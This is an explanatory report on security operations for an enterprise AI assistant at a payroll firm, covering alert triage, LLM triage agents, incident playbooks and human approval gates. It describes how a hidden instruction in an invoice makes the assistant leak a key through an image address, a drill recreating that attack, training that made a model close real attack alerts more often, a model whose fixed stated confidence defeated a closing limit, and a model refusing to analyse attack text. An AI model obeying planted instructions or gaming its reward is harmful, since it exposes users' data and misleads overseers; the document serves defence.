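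Canale judged detection methods by the share of attacks they found within a daily budget of false alarms. The calculation sorts a method's alerts by score and counts the attacks found before the false alarms exceed the budget. At a simulated company of 200 people, signature rules, which compare single events with fixed patterns, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, those alarms would keep 145 analysts busy full-time. Within a budget of 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1% of the attacks. A pattern either matches or doesn't, which gives software little basis for ranking real attacks above false alarms. The best system that combined signals found 65% of the attacks within a budget of one false alarm a day.

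As a company grows, its traffic increases, but the number of analysts reviewing alerts may not. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger and kept the limit at ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks that one system found fell from 62% to 32%.

A fixed score threshold doesn't guarantee that a team stays within its limit on false alarms. Canale set thresholds on three separately generated simulations of the company and applied them to seven others. For the better systems, false alarms averaged close to ten a day, but two to four of the seven simulations went over ten. A team can instead read a fixed number of top-ranked cases each day. Analysts reading ten a day would have found 46% of the attacks using the graph of linked entities and 21% without it. But on a day with twelve real leaks, a limit of ten leaves at least two for the next day, which is another reason to let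 some alerts skip the ranking.

A team can meet any limit on false alarms by switching off rules, so a low number means little unless the team also knows what share of leaks it finds.

### What Microsoft's triage agents consider

Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for protecting and governing data. It includes two triage agents, programs that use language models to rank alerts. One handles DLP alerts. The other handles insider-risk alerts, which concern possible harm by an organisation's own staff. Both sort alerts into "needs attention", "less urgent" and "not categorized". According to Microsoft's documentation and Microsoft's *Enhancements to the Data Security Triage Agent* (2026), they consider these factors:

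| Agent | Factor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| DLP | Content | Types of sensitive data in the files; a label that someone removed or downgraded |
| DLP | Route out | Sensitive data shared outside the organisation |
| DLP | Policy | The mode of the DLP policy and the actions its rules take |
| Insider risk | Activity | Behaviour with a high risk of taking data out; earlier alerts |
| Insider risk | User | Role, last working day, number of open cases |

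The DLP agent gives the most weight to content, so it may rank a leak low if the text contains no recognisable type of data. The insider-risk agent can use behaviour instead. A later Microsoft demonstration showed an alert about an engineer who was about to leave the company and had given a personal Gmail account access to an internal site. Nothing on the site matched the usual types of sensitive data. The engineer's last day was four days after the alert, which also made it urgent.

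Microsoft says its DLP agent handles alerts only from email, Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and devices, a list that doesn't include Copilot. Yet Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent* presents the agent as an answer to the growing number of alerts from people's use of AI. Customers with DLP rules for Copilot should test whether the agent ranks those alerts. If an alert covers ten or more files, the agent examines only the ten that look riskiest. It may also mark an alert "not categorized" because of a server error, so analysts have to read those alerts themselves.

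Administrators can give the DLP agent instructions in ordinary language, which it turns into a logical condition. An example in Microsoft's documentation shows why someone should check the result. The instruction covers alerts about tax or finance that contain more than five card or social security numbers, but the condition also accepts exactly five. If "and" takes precedence over "or", as in most programming languages, the condition also matches any tax document, even one with no such numbers. Microsoft now has the agent display its interpretation for approval before applying it.

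Analysts can also correct the agent's ranking. In Microsoft's first demonstration, the presenter lowered the ranking of an alert about card details sent to a trusted partner, and added the recipient's address so that similar alerts would rank lower too. This saves time, but if someone takes over the partner's mailbox, alerts about leaks to it will also rank low.

In the same demonstration, the agent reduced 385 alerts to 17 that needed attention, and in the later one it reduced 200 to 40. These are Microsoft's claims about its own product. Microsoft did not say how many of the 368 and 160 alerts that the agents ranked lower were real leaks.

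Neither agent closes the "less urgent" alerts. But a team that never reaches the end of its queue won't read them, so ranking a real alert too low has the same effect as closing it.

### May a language model close alerts alone?

If nobody reads the bottom of the queue anyway, why not let a model close it? The argument has four premises:

1. Analysts can't read every alert, so they already overlook some real leaks.
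2. Most alerts are false, so most closures would be correct.
3. A language model can gather the evidence that an analyst would gather, and judge it well enough to tell real alerts from false ones.
4. The time it saves is worth more than the leaks it misses.

Therefore, a model may close alerts without a person's agreement.

Few people dispute that analysts are overloaded, but the rarity of real alerts is a weaker reason to let a model close alerts than it seems. If 82% of alerts are harmless, a program that closes every alert is right 82% of the time but misses every attack. The argument depends on how many real alerts the model closes and how much harm each mistake does.

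### ALERT-BENCH and AIDA

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays recorded company logs through a working SIEM. The model receives one alert, searches the logs for evidence, and either escalates the alert to an analyst or dismisses it. The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, 225 of which were attack-related.

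The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest allowed up to three searches and then a decision. The second let each result guide the next search. The third took a majority vote of three investigations, the fourth asked the model to review its own decision, and the fifth had it write and answer checking questions. The simplest method did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The method with checking questions did worst, missing 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text.

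Many of the mistakes came after searches that found nothing. The approach in which each result guided the next search dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. At Tarn, a model might search for Priya's email address in a log that lists people by employee number, find nothing, and close an alert about a real leak.

Rechecking decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. When the model reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 and changed 79 from right to wrong. The checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The approaches also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although only a dismissal ends the investigation.

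However, the five approaches missed different attacks. Escalating every alert that at least one of them escalated would have caught 88% of the attack alerts and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. The Strategist, a language model, plans the searches and writes a verdict with supporting evidence. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or asks for more searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence.

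With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Only 12 of the escalated alerts were false alarms. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents to process.

The debate between the roles seems to explain little of the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all correctly, but in every case the Strategist had decided to escalate a harmless alert. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full design while using less than a fifth as much text. So the better detection probably comes from how the Strategist gathers evidence, while the other roles reduce false alarms.

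AIDA's detection rate depended heavily on the model. On the same subset, it caught 93% of the attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts because the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a larger scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the other roles accepted that result.

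The biggest weakness is the test set, in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from web reconnaissance, where an attacker scans a site for hidden folders or known flaws. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and caused no false alarms, which is better than AIDA's result. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means few attacks in the set resemble ordinary work. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts outside web reconnaissance.

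Leaks from AI assistants resemble ordinary work, and ALERT-BENCH contains no such leaks. At Tarn, for example, a rule flags a home address whether Priya needs it for a letter or a thief is using her login.

Wei and colleagues used alerts from real companies, so their test is more realistic in that respect. Their system, CORTEX, splits each investigation among several agents and escalates an alert if any part of the investigation supports doing so. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Some of the researchers work for a security vendor. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear, and it might refer to real alerts that the system closed.

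### What a missed leak costs

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on how much work an overlooked leak causes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 alerts at Tarn are real and that, as before, reading an alert takes 15 minutes and an overlooked leak causes 40 hours of work. A model that closes nearly all the false alarms saves about 245 hours. If it misses 40.4% of the real alerts, it overlooks eight leaks, which cause about 320 hours of work, so Tarn is worse off. If it misses 3.1%, the expected extra work is only 25 hours.

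If a missed leak adds that much work, closing alerts without human review saves time overall with AIDA but not with the five common approaches, assuming AIDA's miss rate holds for leaks from assistants. But some leaks take far more work. If missing one adds 400 hours, as a leak of a client's whole payroll easily could, even AIDA's mistakes would take slightly more time than it saves. A model might therefore reasonably close alerts about single home addresses but not alerts about bulk theft.

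This comparison favours the analysts because it assumes they would read all 1,000 alerts and recognise every leak. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test people on the same alerts, so their results can't show whether a model does worse than a tired analyst.

### Limiting what the model may close

An attack can trigger several alerts, and closing one does little harm if an analyst reads another. Canale therefore counted the attacks that each model erased, meaning that it left them with no alerts. In a two-day simulation, each model received fused alerts and the events behind them. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but each erased 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%).

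Canale then built a complete pipeline that applies a fixed policy before the model, Gemini 4, can close any alerts. The policy sends rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts. Gemini 4 may close the rest, but only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

| Set-up | Worlds | Attacks found | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fusion, no model | 1 | 53% | 32.7 |
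| Simple fusion, then Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Simple fusion, then Gemini 4 | 1 | 37% | 3.3 |
| Complete pipeline without the model | 3 | 61% | 17.8 |
| Complete pipeline with Gemini 4 | 3 | 61% | 5.8 |
| Complete pipeline with Gemini 4, fresh worlds | 3 | 57% | 5.8 |

In the first three worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on that verdict, and the model dismissed none of them. It dismissed four attacks in three new worlds generated after Canale had finalized the design.

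Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Each of those 25 attacks still had another alert open because the graph had spread the evidence over several people, devices and accounts. The result therefore owes more to these extra alerts than to good judgement. If Tarn merges linked alerts into one case to save its analysts work, it loses this protection, because closing the case would close every alert in it. A model that is allowed to close whole cases needs stricter limits than Canale's.

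Better input also mattered more than the limits. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with alerts from simple fusion and 67% with alerts from tuned rules and the graph, with the same number of false alarms. But tuned rules are weaker against types of attack that nobody tuned them for. The whole pipeline detected 17% of those attacks, compared with 88% of familiar types.

A model's stated confidence is a poor safeguard against wrongly closing alerts. Canale trained a small model on examples that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the model then stated 0.9 in every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert. One version closed the alerts for 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. Tarn shouldn't rank alerts by a model's stated confidence until it has compared many of those confidence values with what the alerts turned out to be.

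Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale gave a model 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 point for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was false. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns *p*/2. Closing therefore pays whenever

1 − 2*p* > *p*/2, or *p* < 0.4

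With Tarn's figures of 15 minutes and 40 hours, closing an alert saves time on average only when *p* is below about 0.6%. In all six of Canale's training runs, the share of unfamiliar types of attack alerts that the model closed rose, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the points caused the increase but couldn't test this directly.

These figures come from the same simulation, which had about 49 attacks a day, none of them through an AI assistant. Text written by an attacker can also sway the model's verdict.

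### Checking the closed alerts

A team that lets a model close alerts needs to know how many of those alerts were real leaks, which it can't tell from the queue. Tarn's analysts could reread a random sample of closed alerts. If they reread *n* alerts and find no real leaks, they can be 95% confident that real leaks make up less than about 3/*n* of all closed alerts. To show that the share is below 0.6%, they would have to reread 500 alerts without finding a leak, which would take 50 days at ten a day.

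Tarn can estimate the model's miss rate more quickly by planting test leaks than by rereading closed alerts. If it puts 100 invented leaks through the assistant and the model passes every resulting alert to an analyst, the model probably misses fewer than 3% of leaks of that kind. But the test covers only leaks that someone at Tarn has thought of, so the analysts should also keep rereading some of the closed alerts.

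## Playbooks that start from an alert

When an analyst decides that an alert is real and a working key has just left the company, responders have little time to find out who owns the key or which system to disconnect. A playbook answers such questions in advance for one kind of alert.

### Policies, checklists, scripts and playbooks

A playbook puts the response tasks in order and includes the decisions between them. Scripts can carry out some steps and people the others. A policy sets a rule, such as "revoke exposed keys without delay", but doesn't explain how to follow it. A checklist names the tasks but leaves the reader to work out the exceptions. An automation script runs commands, and might revoke whichever key an analyst enters, even if that stops the pay run.

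Organisations use the word "playbook" loosely. *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 1,217 playbooks and found ambiguity in how organisations define and adapt them, according to *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues, 2025). The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* that Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) wrote for state agencies is mostly a checklist with deadlines.

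According to *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, standard procedures are meant to make every analyst respond to the same incident in a similar way, and playbooks can partly make up for a lack of experience. But the playbook has to be specific. Tsirakis and colleagues note that published guides often lack the practical detail that less experienced technicians need. An expert can act on "Isolate the affected system", but a new analyst at Tarn needs to know which system it is and how to disconnect it.

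### How an alert starts a playbook

CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a standard format for playbooks that both people and software can read. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* allows these types of step:

| Step type | What it does |
|---|---|
| Start, end | Mark where the playbook starts and where it or a branch ends |
| Action | Runs one or more commands in order |
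| Playbook-action | Runs another playbook |
| Parallel | Runs several branches at once and waits for all of them to finish |
| If-condition | Tests a condition and takes a branch according to the result |
| Switch-condition | Chooses between several branches |
| While-condition | Repeats a branch as long as a condition holds |

A command can be code for software to run or a "manual" instruction to a person, such as OASIS's example "Disconnect the machine from the network and call the SOC on-call person". An action can lead to different steps depending on whether it succeeds, and it can have a time limit. In another example, OASIS gives a person 60 seconds to disconnect several machines before the software counts the step as failed. Tarn should allow more time for manual steps and have the software call a second person if the first doesn't respond.

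The format has no field for the type of alert that should start a playbook. Tarn has to make that link in the software that runs its playbooks, for example with a table that matches alert types to playbooks. Starting one playbook per case is safer than starting one per alert, because two alerts about the same key could otherwise start two playbooks, and one might delete the conversation before the other has copied it.

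The alert also fills in the playbook's variables, which are named blanks in the commands. Tarn's playbook for leaked keys needs the session and trace identifiers, the key's issuer and last four characters, the outside address, and the connector (the assistant's link to a data source or tool) that supplied the key. The software may write variables to its own logs, so the full key should stay in the restricted prompt log, where steps that need it can fetch it.

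The outside address needs care too, because an attacker may have chosen it. If the software pastes it into a command line, a specially written address could run the attacker's code on the system Tarn uses to respond. The software should first check that the text is a valid address, then pass it on only as data.

### A playbook for a leaked key

Suppose another invoice with a hidden instruction makes the assistant take a key from an engineer's note and put it in an image address on an unfamiliar site while it answers Priya. The key opens the cloud storage where Tarn keeps payslips. Tarn's playbook might look like this:

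| Step | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Start | The alert fills in the variables. |
| 2. Save the evidence | Action | Software copies the prompt, the exact reply, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the matching proxy log to a store that nobody can edit. After 30 seconds, the playbook moves on even if the copy is incomplete. |
| 3. Confirm that the key is live | Action, if-condition | Software checks the key with its issuer. If the key is dead, the software ends the session and passes the case to an analyst. If the key works, or the issuer doesn't answer within ten seconds, the playbook continues. |
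| 4. End the session | Action | Software cancels any running tool calls and locks the conversation. |
| 5. Revoke the key | Action | Software revokes the key and any temporary credentials that came from it, then checks that the key no longer works. If this fails, a manual command tells an analyst to phone the key's owner and the issuer. |
| 6. Switch off the connector | Action | Software cuts the assistant off from the engineers' notes and blocks the outside site. |
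| 7. Clean up and investigate | Parallel | Steps 7a and 7b run at the same time. |
| 7a. Remove the key | Action, manual | Software copies the assistant's memory, search index and cache. Software and analysts then remove the key and the hidden instruction from the original files, the chat history, the memory, the index and the cache. |
| 7b. Look for use and notify | Manual, playbook-action | An analyst searches the issuer's log for any use of the key and tells the key's owner, Priya and any affected clients. If someone has used the key, the playbook for data theft starts. |
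| 8. Reopen in stages | While-condition | Analysts test the repair and reconnect one group of users at a time. |
| 9. End | End | The case is ready for review. |

Some of these steps may need a manager's approval before they run.

### Saving evidence and stopping the leak

CoSAI's advice to make forensic copies before containment conflicts with the need for speed. Suppose a thief can download 500 payslips a minute with the key. If Tarn spent 30 seconds on copies before revoking the key, the thief could download up to 250 payslips in that time. If Tarn also copied the memory, the index and the cache first, and this took 40 minutes, the thief could download up to 20,000.

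Tarn can avoid most of this conflict by copying each piece of evidence just before the step that would destroy it. Ending a session may delete temporary files, so Tarn should copy those immediately. Revoking the key changes nothing in the assistant's memory, index or cache, so copying those can wait until step 7a.

Virginia ODGA's template lists preserving evidence as a task for the first hour and disabling API keys as one for the first four hours. In four hours, the thief could download 120,000 payslips. That is too long to leave a key active when an outsider holds it, though it may be fine for some of the many other kinds of AI incident the template covers.

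### When to revoke the key

Guides differ on whether to revoke a leaked key before finding out what depends on it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Fix a Leaked API Key*, a guide for programmers, puts revocation first. HashiCorp's *Well-Architected Framework* also advises replacing a leaked secret immediately and assuming it is already compromised. GitGuardian's *What to Do if You Expose a Secret* puts replacing the secret sixth of eight steps, after finding out what will break.

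Both orders can go wrong. Doppler's *Secrets incident response* (2026) describes a startup where attackers used a Google key to run up a bill of $82,314 before a developer noticed. He revoked the key at once, which broke the company's own production systems. The trade-off is real, even though HashiCorp, GitGuardian and Doppler all sell tools for handling secrets.

The alert can help decide which order is better. Suppose revoking the payslip key without preparation causes an outage that costs Tarn £3,000. Checking what depends on the key would avoid the outage but take 30 minutes, in which a thief could do £100,000 of harm. If *p* is the chance that a thief uses the key in that time, checking first is worthwhile only when

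100,000 × *p* < 3,000

or when *p* is below 3%. For a key that has gone to an unfamiliar site, *p* is probably much higher, so Tarn should revoke it first. If only Priya has seen the key, Tarn can probably afford to check. It would rarely face this choice if it kept a list of the services that use each key.

Replacing a key doesn't always revoke it. Some issuers let the old key keep working for a while alongside the new one, which is convenient for planned changes but leaves the thief with access. That is why step 5 tests whether the old key still works.

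### Why the other steps come in this order

Ending the session takes about a second and stops the assistant from sending anything else from that conversation, so it comes before revoking the key, which depends on an outside company. The connector should be off before anyone creates a new key. Otherwise, an engineer might paste the new key into the same note, and the assistant could leak that one too.

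Switching off one connector is also less disruptive than switching off the assistant. If 4% of Tarn's 10,000 daily requests use the engineers' notes, step 6 affects 400 requests a day. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends preparing containment measures of different strengths for each AI system, including a way to cut off a single connector within minutes without redeploying the whole application.

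By step 7a the key is useless, so removing its copies is less urgent than removing the hidden instruction, which could make the assistant steal another secret. Analysts should clean the note and the invoice before the index, because the software may rebuild the index from them overnight. They should also check for old versions. HashiCorp warns that a secret deleted from source code remains in the version history, and a shared note may keep a history too.

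The search in step 7b should go back to the day Tarn created the key, since the assistant may not have been the first to leak it. The live check in step 3 may appear in the issuer's log as a use of the key, so the playbook should record when it ran. Meghnagi and colleagues also advise finding out what an attacker could have reached from the compromised session, which in Priya's case includes every client folder she can open. They warn that a language model may refuse to analyse the attack because its safety rules treat the text as harmful, so analysts should arrange access to another model in advance.

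Notification belongs in 7b because step 7 runs its branches in parallel and ends only when all of them finish. If notification came after step 7 and rebuilding the index took six hours, clients wouldn't be notified until the rebuild finished.

Before reopening, analysts should try the attack again several times, because the assistant's behaviour varies. If the original attack worked in 20% of attempts, a single attempt would fail 80% of the time even without a repair. The chance of seeing only failures without a repair drops below 5% after 14 attempts, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. Tarn could then reconnect a few engineers, and then the support staff. The block on the outsider's site should stay.

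### When there is nothing to revoke

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy of it useless, and a bank can replace a leaked card number. Tarn can't revoke or replace a home address or a salary. Like most personal data, these stay accurate after a leak, so the playbook has to concentrate on limiting further copies and finding out who has seen the data.

| Step | Personal data | Another tenant's data |
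|---|---|---|
| Confirm the leak | Check whether the reader is the person in the record or needs the data for work | Check which tenant owns the record |
| Contain it | Lock the conversation and cancel sharing links and unsent emails | Switch off the faulty function for all tenants |
| Instead of revoking | Ask each recipient to delete the data | Ask the client that received the data to delete it |
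| Remove copies | Delete the data from places where it doesn't belong | Copy the cache, then empty it |
| Investigate | Find out who opened or forwarded the data | Search old logs for other mismatches |
| Notify | Tell the people in the record, or the client that employs them | Tell both clients |

In Virginia ODGA's example, an employee pastes a citizen's complaint, with a name and address, into a public chatbot. Staff record what the employee entered and count the people affected. They then try to remove the data, and log each deletion and its time. The log matters because Tarn may never be able to prove that a recipient or an outside company has deleted every copy. The evidence Tarn saves contains the same personal data, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

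Ending one session does little to stop a tenant mismatch, because the tenants share the faulty code. Tarn also has to look for earlier leaks. If a software change introduced the fault 30 days ago, Tarn would have to compare the tenants in 300,000 logged requests. At one mismatch per 1,000 requests, it would find about 300. Tarn has to copy the cache before emptying it, because emptying it stops further leaks from stored answers but also deletes what may be the only proof of whose answer the assistant reused.

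### CoSAI's sample playbooks

CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks, which CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* calls "Ready-to-Use". Four cover planted instructions or poisoned data in a working assistant or retrieval system, one covers poisoned training data, and one covers stolen cloud credentials. The framework gives "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook but includes no full playbook for an assistant that leaks data.

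Five of the six samples don't follow the CACAO format. They use a step type called "decision", which isn't on OASIS's closed list of step types or in the version of that list CoSAI gives just before the samples. Their actions have descriptions but lack the commands the format requires, so software couldn't run them as written. Their playbook type, "incident-response", isn't one of the eight standard types, but OASIS allows authors to add types. The sample on training data comes closest to the format, with commands and the right step types. The format also requires each action to name who or what carries it out, which this sample doesn't do, but one of OASIS's own examples has the same omission.

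The missing steps are a bigger problem than the step names, which an engineer could correct quickly. None of the samples has a separate step for saving evidence before containment, despite CoSAI's own advice. The sample on planted instructions usefully has separate branches for instructions in a user's message, in retrieved web content and in the assistant's configuration. For web content, however, it filters the retrieved documents without ending the session, so an instruction the model has already read could still influence its next reply.

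The sample on cloud credentials is the most useful starting point for Tarn. Its steps are to isolate the affected server, disable the keys, send the logs to the SOC, remove excessive permissions, measure how much data the attacker took, and notify regulators and customers. Tarn would have to add steps for the assistant's session, connectors, memory, index and cache, and for the staged reopening. OASIS says that most shared playbooks need changes before another organisation can use them, and by that standard the samples are a reasonable outline.

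### Testing playbooks and keeping them current

A long playbook can fail often even if each step is fairly reliable. If nine steps each work 95% of the time, independently, all nine work in only 63% of runs. Tarn therefore has to test the whole sequence as well as the individual steps.

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an invented incident, and hands-on drills that test containment and recovery. A team may learn from talking that nobody knows who owns a key, but it has to run the command that revokes the key to find out whether the command still works. For a drill, Tarn could create a real key to an empty storage folder and put it in a note. It could then send the assistant an invoice with a hidden instruction to pass the key to a test site that Tarn controls. After running the playbook, analysts would check that the key no longer works and that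 the assistant can't open the note. They would also search the history, memory, index and cache for the key.

Changes to the assistant can make a playbook incomplete without causing any errors. If Tarn adds a memory feature in June, a playbook written in May won't include a step for deleting the key from memory. A new model might put stolen data in links instead of images, so blocking only images would no longer stop the leak. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after every repair, because a new model version or a change to the assistant's instructions can alter behaviour that seems unrelated. Tarn could also rerun them whenever it adds a connector or when an issuer changes how its keys work. CoSAI suggests reviewing an incident one to two weeks after it is resolved and updating the playbook with what the team has learnt.

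Tsirakis and colleagues list outdated information and confusion over versions among the obstacles to using shared playbooks. CACAO records when someone last changed a playbook and lets its creator set an expiry date or withdraw it permanently. But OASIS doesn't specify how software should handle an old or withdrawn version, so Tarn has to configure its own software to reject one. Tarn also needs a warning before a playbook expires, so that analysts don't discover during a leak that they can't use it.

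An edit to one playbook can also change another. When a step calls a second playbook without naming a version, the software uses the latest version. Corrections spread quickly this way, but an untested edit to Tarn's playbook for data theft would also take effect in step 7b of the leaked-key playbook. Tarn can prevent this by naming the version it has tested and changing it only after another drill.

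## Human approval before high-risk actions

Most steps in Tarn's leaked-key playbook can run without anyone's permission, but some would do so much damage after a false alarm that someone should agree to them first. An approval gate is a step where a named person must agree before the next action runs. Tarn needs gates in two places, which people often confuse because both produce a message with an "Approve" button.

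### Two kinds of gate

The assistant needs human approval for some actions. For example, if Priya asks it to send Corbel's auditor the payroll totals for March, it prepares an email with a spreadsheet attached, and the software holds the email until somebody approves it. Tarn's responders also need approval for some actions. If an analyst suspects that the assistant is leaking salaries and wants to shut it down for all 240 clients, the incident commander, who leads the response, has to agree first.

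No data leaves Tarn while the email waits for approval, and the worst likely result is that the auditor gets the totals late. A delay in approving the shutdown is more harmful because the leak continues in the meantime.

The gates also differ in how often people use them. If 5% of Tarn's 10,000 daily requests lead to outside traffic, a gate on all of it would produce 500 approval requests a day, while a request to shut the assistant down might come once a year. People who approve hundreds of requests get tired and careless. An incident commander who gets one a year is out of practice and may rely heavily on the summary attached to it.

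Priya could approve her own assistant's emails, which would catch some mistakes and some planted instructions. Her approval would not stop Priya herself, or a thief with her login, from sending out salary data. For files about other people, Tarn should ask somebody else to approve.

### What makes an action high-risk

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an assistant's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. For responders, the damage from acting late matters too. Recording how many people an action affects also helps.

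| Action | Can Tarn undo it? | Reach | Harm if wrong | Harm if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves a draft | Yes | One user | Slight | Slight |
| Assistant emails a payroll file outside | No, once someone has opened it | One client's staff | Salaries leak | The recipient waits |
| Responders end one session | Yes | One user | A few minutes' lost work | The leak continues |
| Responders purge the assistant's memory | Only from a copy | All users | Tarn may lose evidence | Planted instructions keep working |
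| Responders shut the assistant down | Yes, but not the lost working time | All 240 clients | Clients may miss a payday | The leak continues |

An action is high-risk if a mistake or a delay could do serious harm that Tarn can't fully undo. Wide reach makes serious harm more likely, so a shutdown counts even though Tarn can switch the assistant back on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also recommends human attention when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the person who delegated the task. At a payroll company, nearly everything the assistant sends affects someone else in this way.

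*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly choosing a level of oversight for each type of action, including deletions, permission changes and external messages. Approval must also come before the harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls an approval request notification rather than control if the assistant has already done something irreversible. In the SearchLeak attack, the browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing, so asking for approval at the end of the reply would have been too late.

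### When responders should act without waiting

A high-risk action doesn't always need prior human approval, because waiting may do more harm than a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a leak is real, *L* the loss for each hour it continues, *t* the wait for approval in hours, and *C* the loss from unnecessary containment.

If the leak is real, Tarn will have to pay for containment either way, so waiting only adds a loss of *Lt*. If the alert is false, acting at once wastes *C*, which a reviewer would have saved. Tarn should therefore act at once if

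*pLt* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *L* is £10,000 an hour and *t* is half an hour. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 10,000 × 0.5 = £1,500.

| Action | *C* | Expected cost of acting at once | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | £200 | £140 | £1,500 | Act |
| Shut the assistant down for everyone | £40,000 | £28,000 | £1,500 | Wait |

Tarn can use the rule with a rough estimate of *p*. With these costs, ending the session at once is better whenever *p* is above about 4%, and shutting everything down at once is better only when *p* is above about 89%. An analyst who can't decide between 20% and 50% would make the same choices at either figure.

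Whether to wait for approval also depends on how long it takes. At *p* = 0.3, it is worth waiting up to about three minutes before ending the session, but more than nine hours before the shutdown.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the action stops the whole leak. If the assistant is leaking through many conversations and this session accounts for 5% of the loss, ending the session half an hour earlier saves £75 on average. That is less than the £140 it costs, so Tarn should look for a different step.

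It also assumes that losses build at a steady rate. A thief who can copy everything in ten minutes will finish before a half-hour wait ends, so most of the benefit of acting comes in those first minutes. The cost of containment also varies, since a shutdown on payday is much worse than one on a Sunday. An average can hide a small chance of a loss that would ruin the company, and Tarn may reasonably pay extra to avoid that risk.

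The most important assumption is that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share *m* of real leaks, that each such mistake adds a loss of *H* before someone corrects it, and that the reviewer correctly rejects a share *r* of needless containment. The rule becomes

*p*(*Lt* + *mH*) > (1 − *p*)*rC*

If a reviewer approves everything, *m* and *r* are both 0. The right-hand side is then zero, so the gate delays containment and saves nothing. For the shutdown, the gate is worth its half-hour delay only if the reviewer rejects more than 5.4% (1,500/28,000) of needless shutdowns.

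Wrong refusals raise the share of needless shutdowns the commander must reject to justify requiring approval. If the commander dismisses one real leak in ten and each mistake takes a day to discover, *H* is £240,000. Requiring approval then costs 0.3 × (5,000 + 24,000) = £8,700, and the commander has to reject at least 31% of needless shutdowns to offset it.

### The parts of a gate

A gate needs more than an approver and a button. Here is how Tarn might set up one of each kind:

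| Part | Assistant emails a payroll file | Responders shut the assistant down |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The user's request, the recipient, the file and where its contents came from | What is still leaking, who would lose service and which smaller steps have already run |
| Named approver | The client's account manager | The incident commander |
| Deputy | Another account manager | The deputy on that night's rota |
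| Expiry | One hour, or any change to the file or recipient | 30 minutes, or any important new evidence |
| Default on silence | The email stays unsent | The request goes to the deputy after ten minutes, while smaller steps continue |
| Second approver | For files that cover a client's whole staff | Before reopening, not before the shutdown |
| Emergency override | None | The senior analyst may act alone if the decision rule favours it |
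| Record | Who decided, when, why and on what evidence | The same, with a review of any override the next working day |

Deputies matter most at night. If the commander answers within ten minutes 80% of the time and otherwise sleeps through the request for four hours, the average wait is 56 minutes. If an equally reliable deputy gets the request after ten minutes, the average falls to about 21 minutes.

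Approvals need to expire because circumstances change. Permission to shut down at 02:00, when few people are working, shouldn't still apply at 09:00 on payday. For the assistant's approval gate, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that ties each approval to the exact action the person reviewed and checks again if the details change. Otherwise, a planted instruction could replace the contents of a spreadsheet after the account manager had approved it.

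*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. The checker blocks dangerous actions and lets the assistant try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person, or stops if it is running where it can't ask anyone. Stopping is usually the right default for an assistant, but Tarn's responders can't leave a real leak alone because nobody answered.

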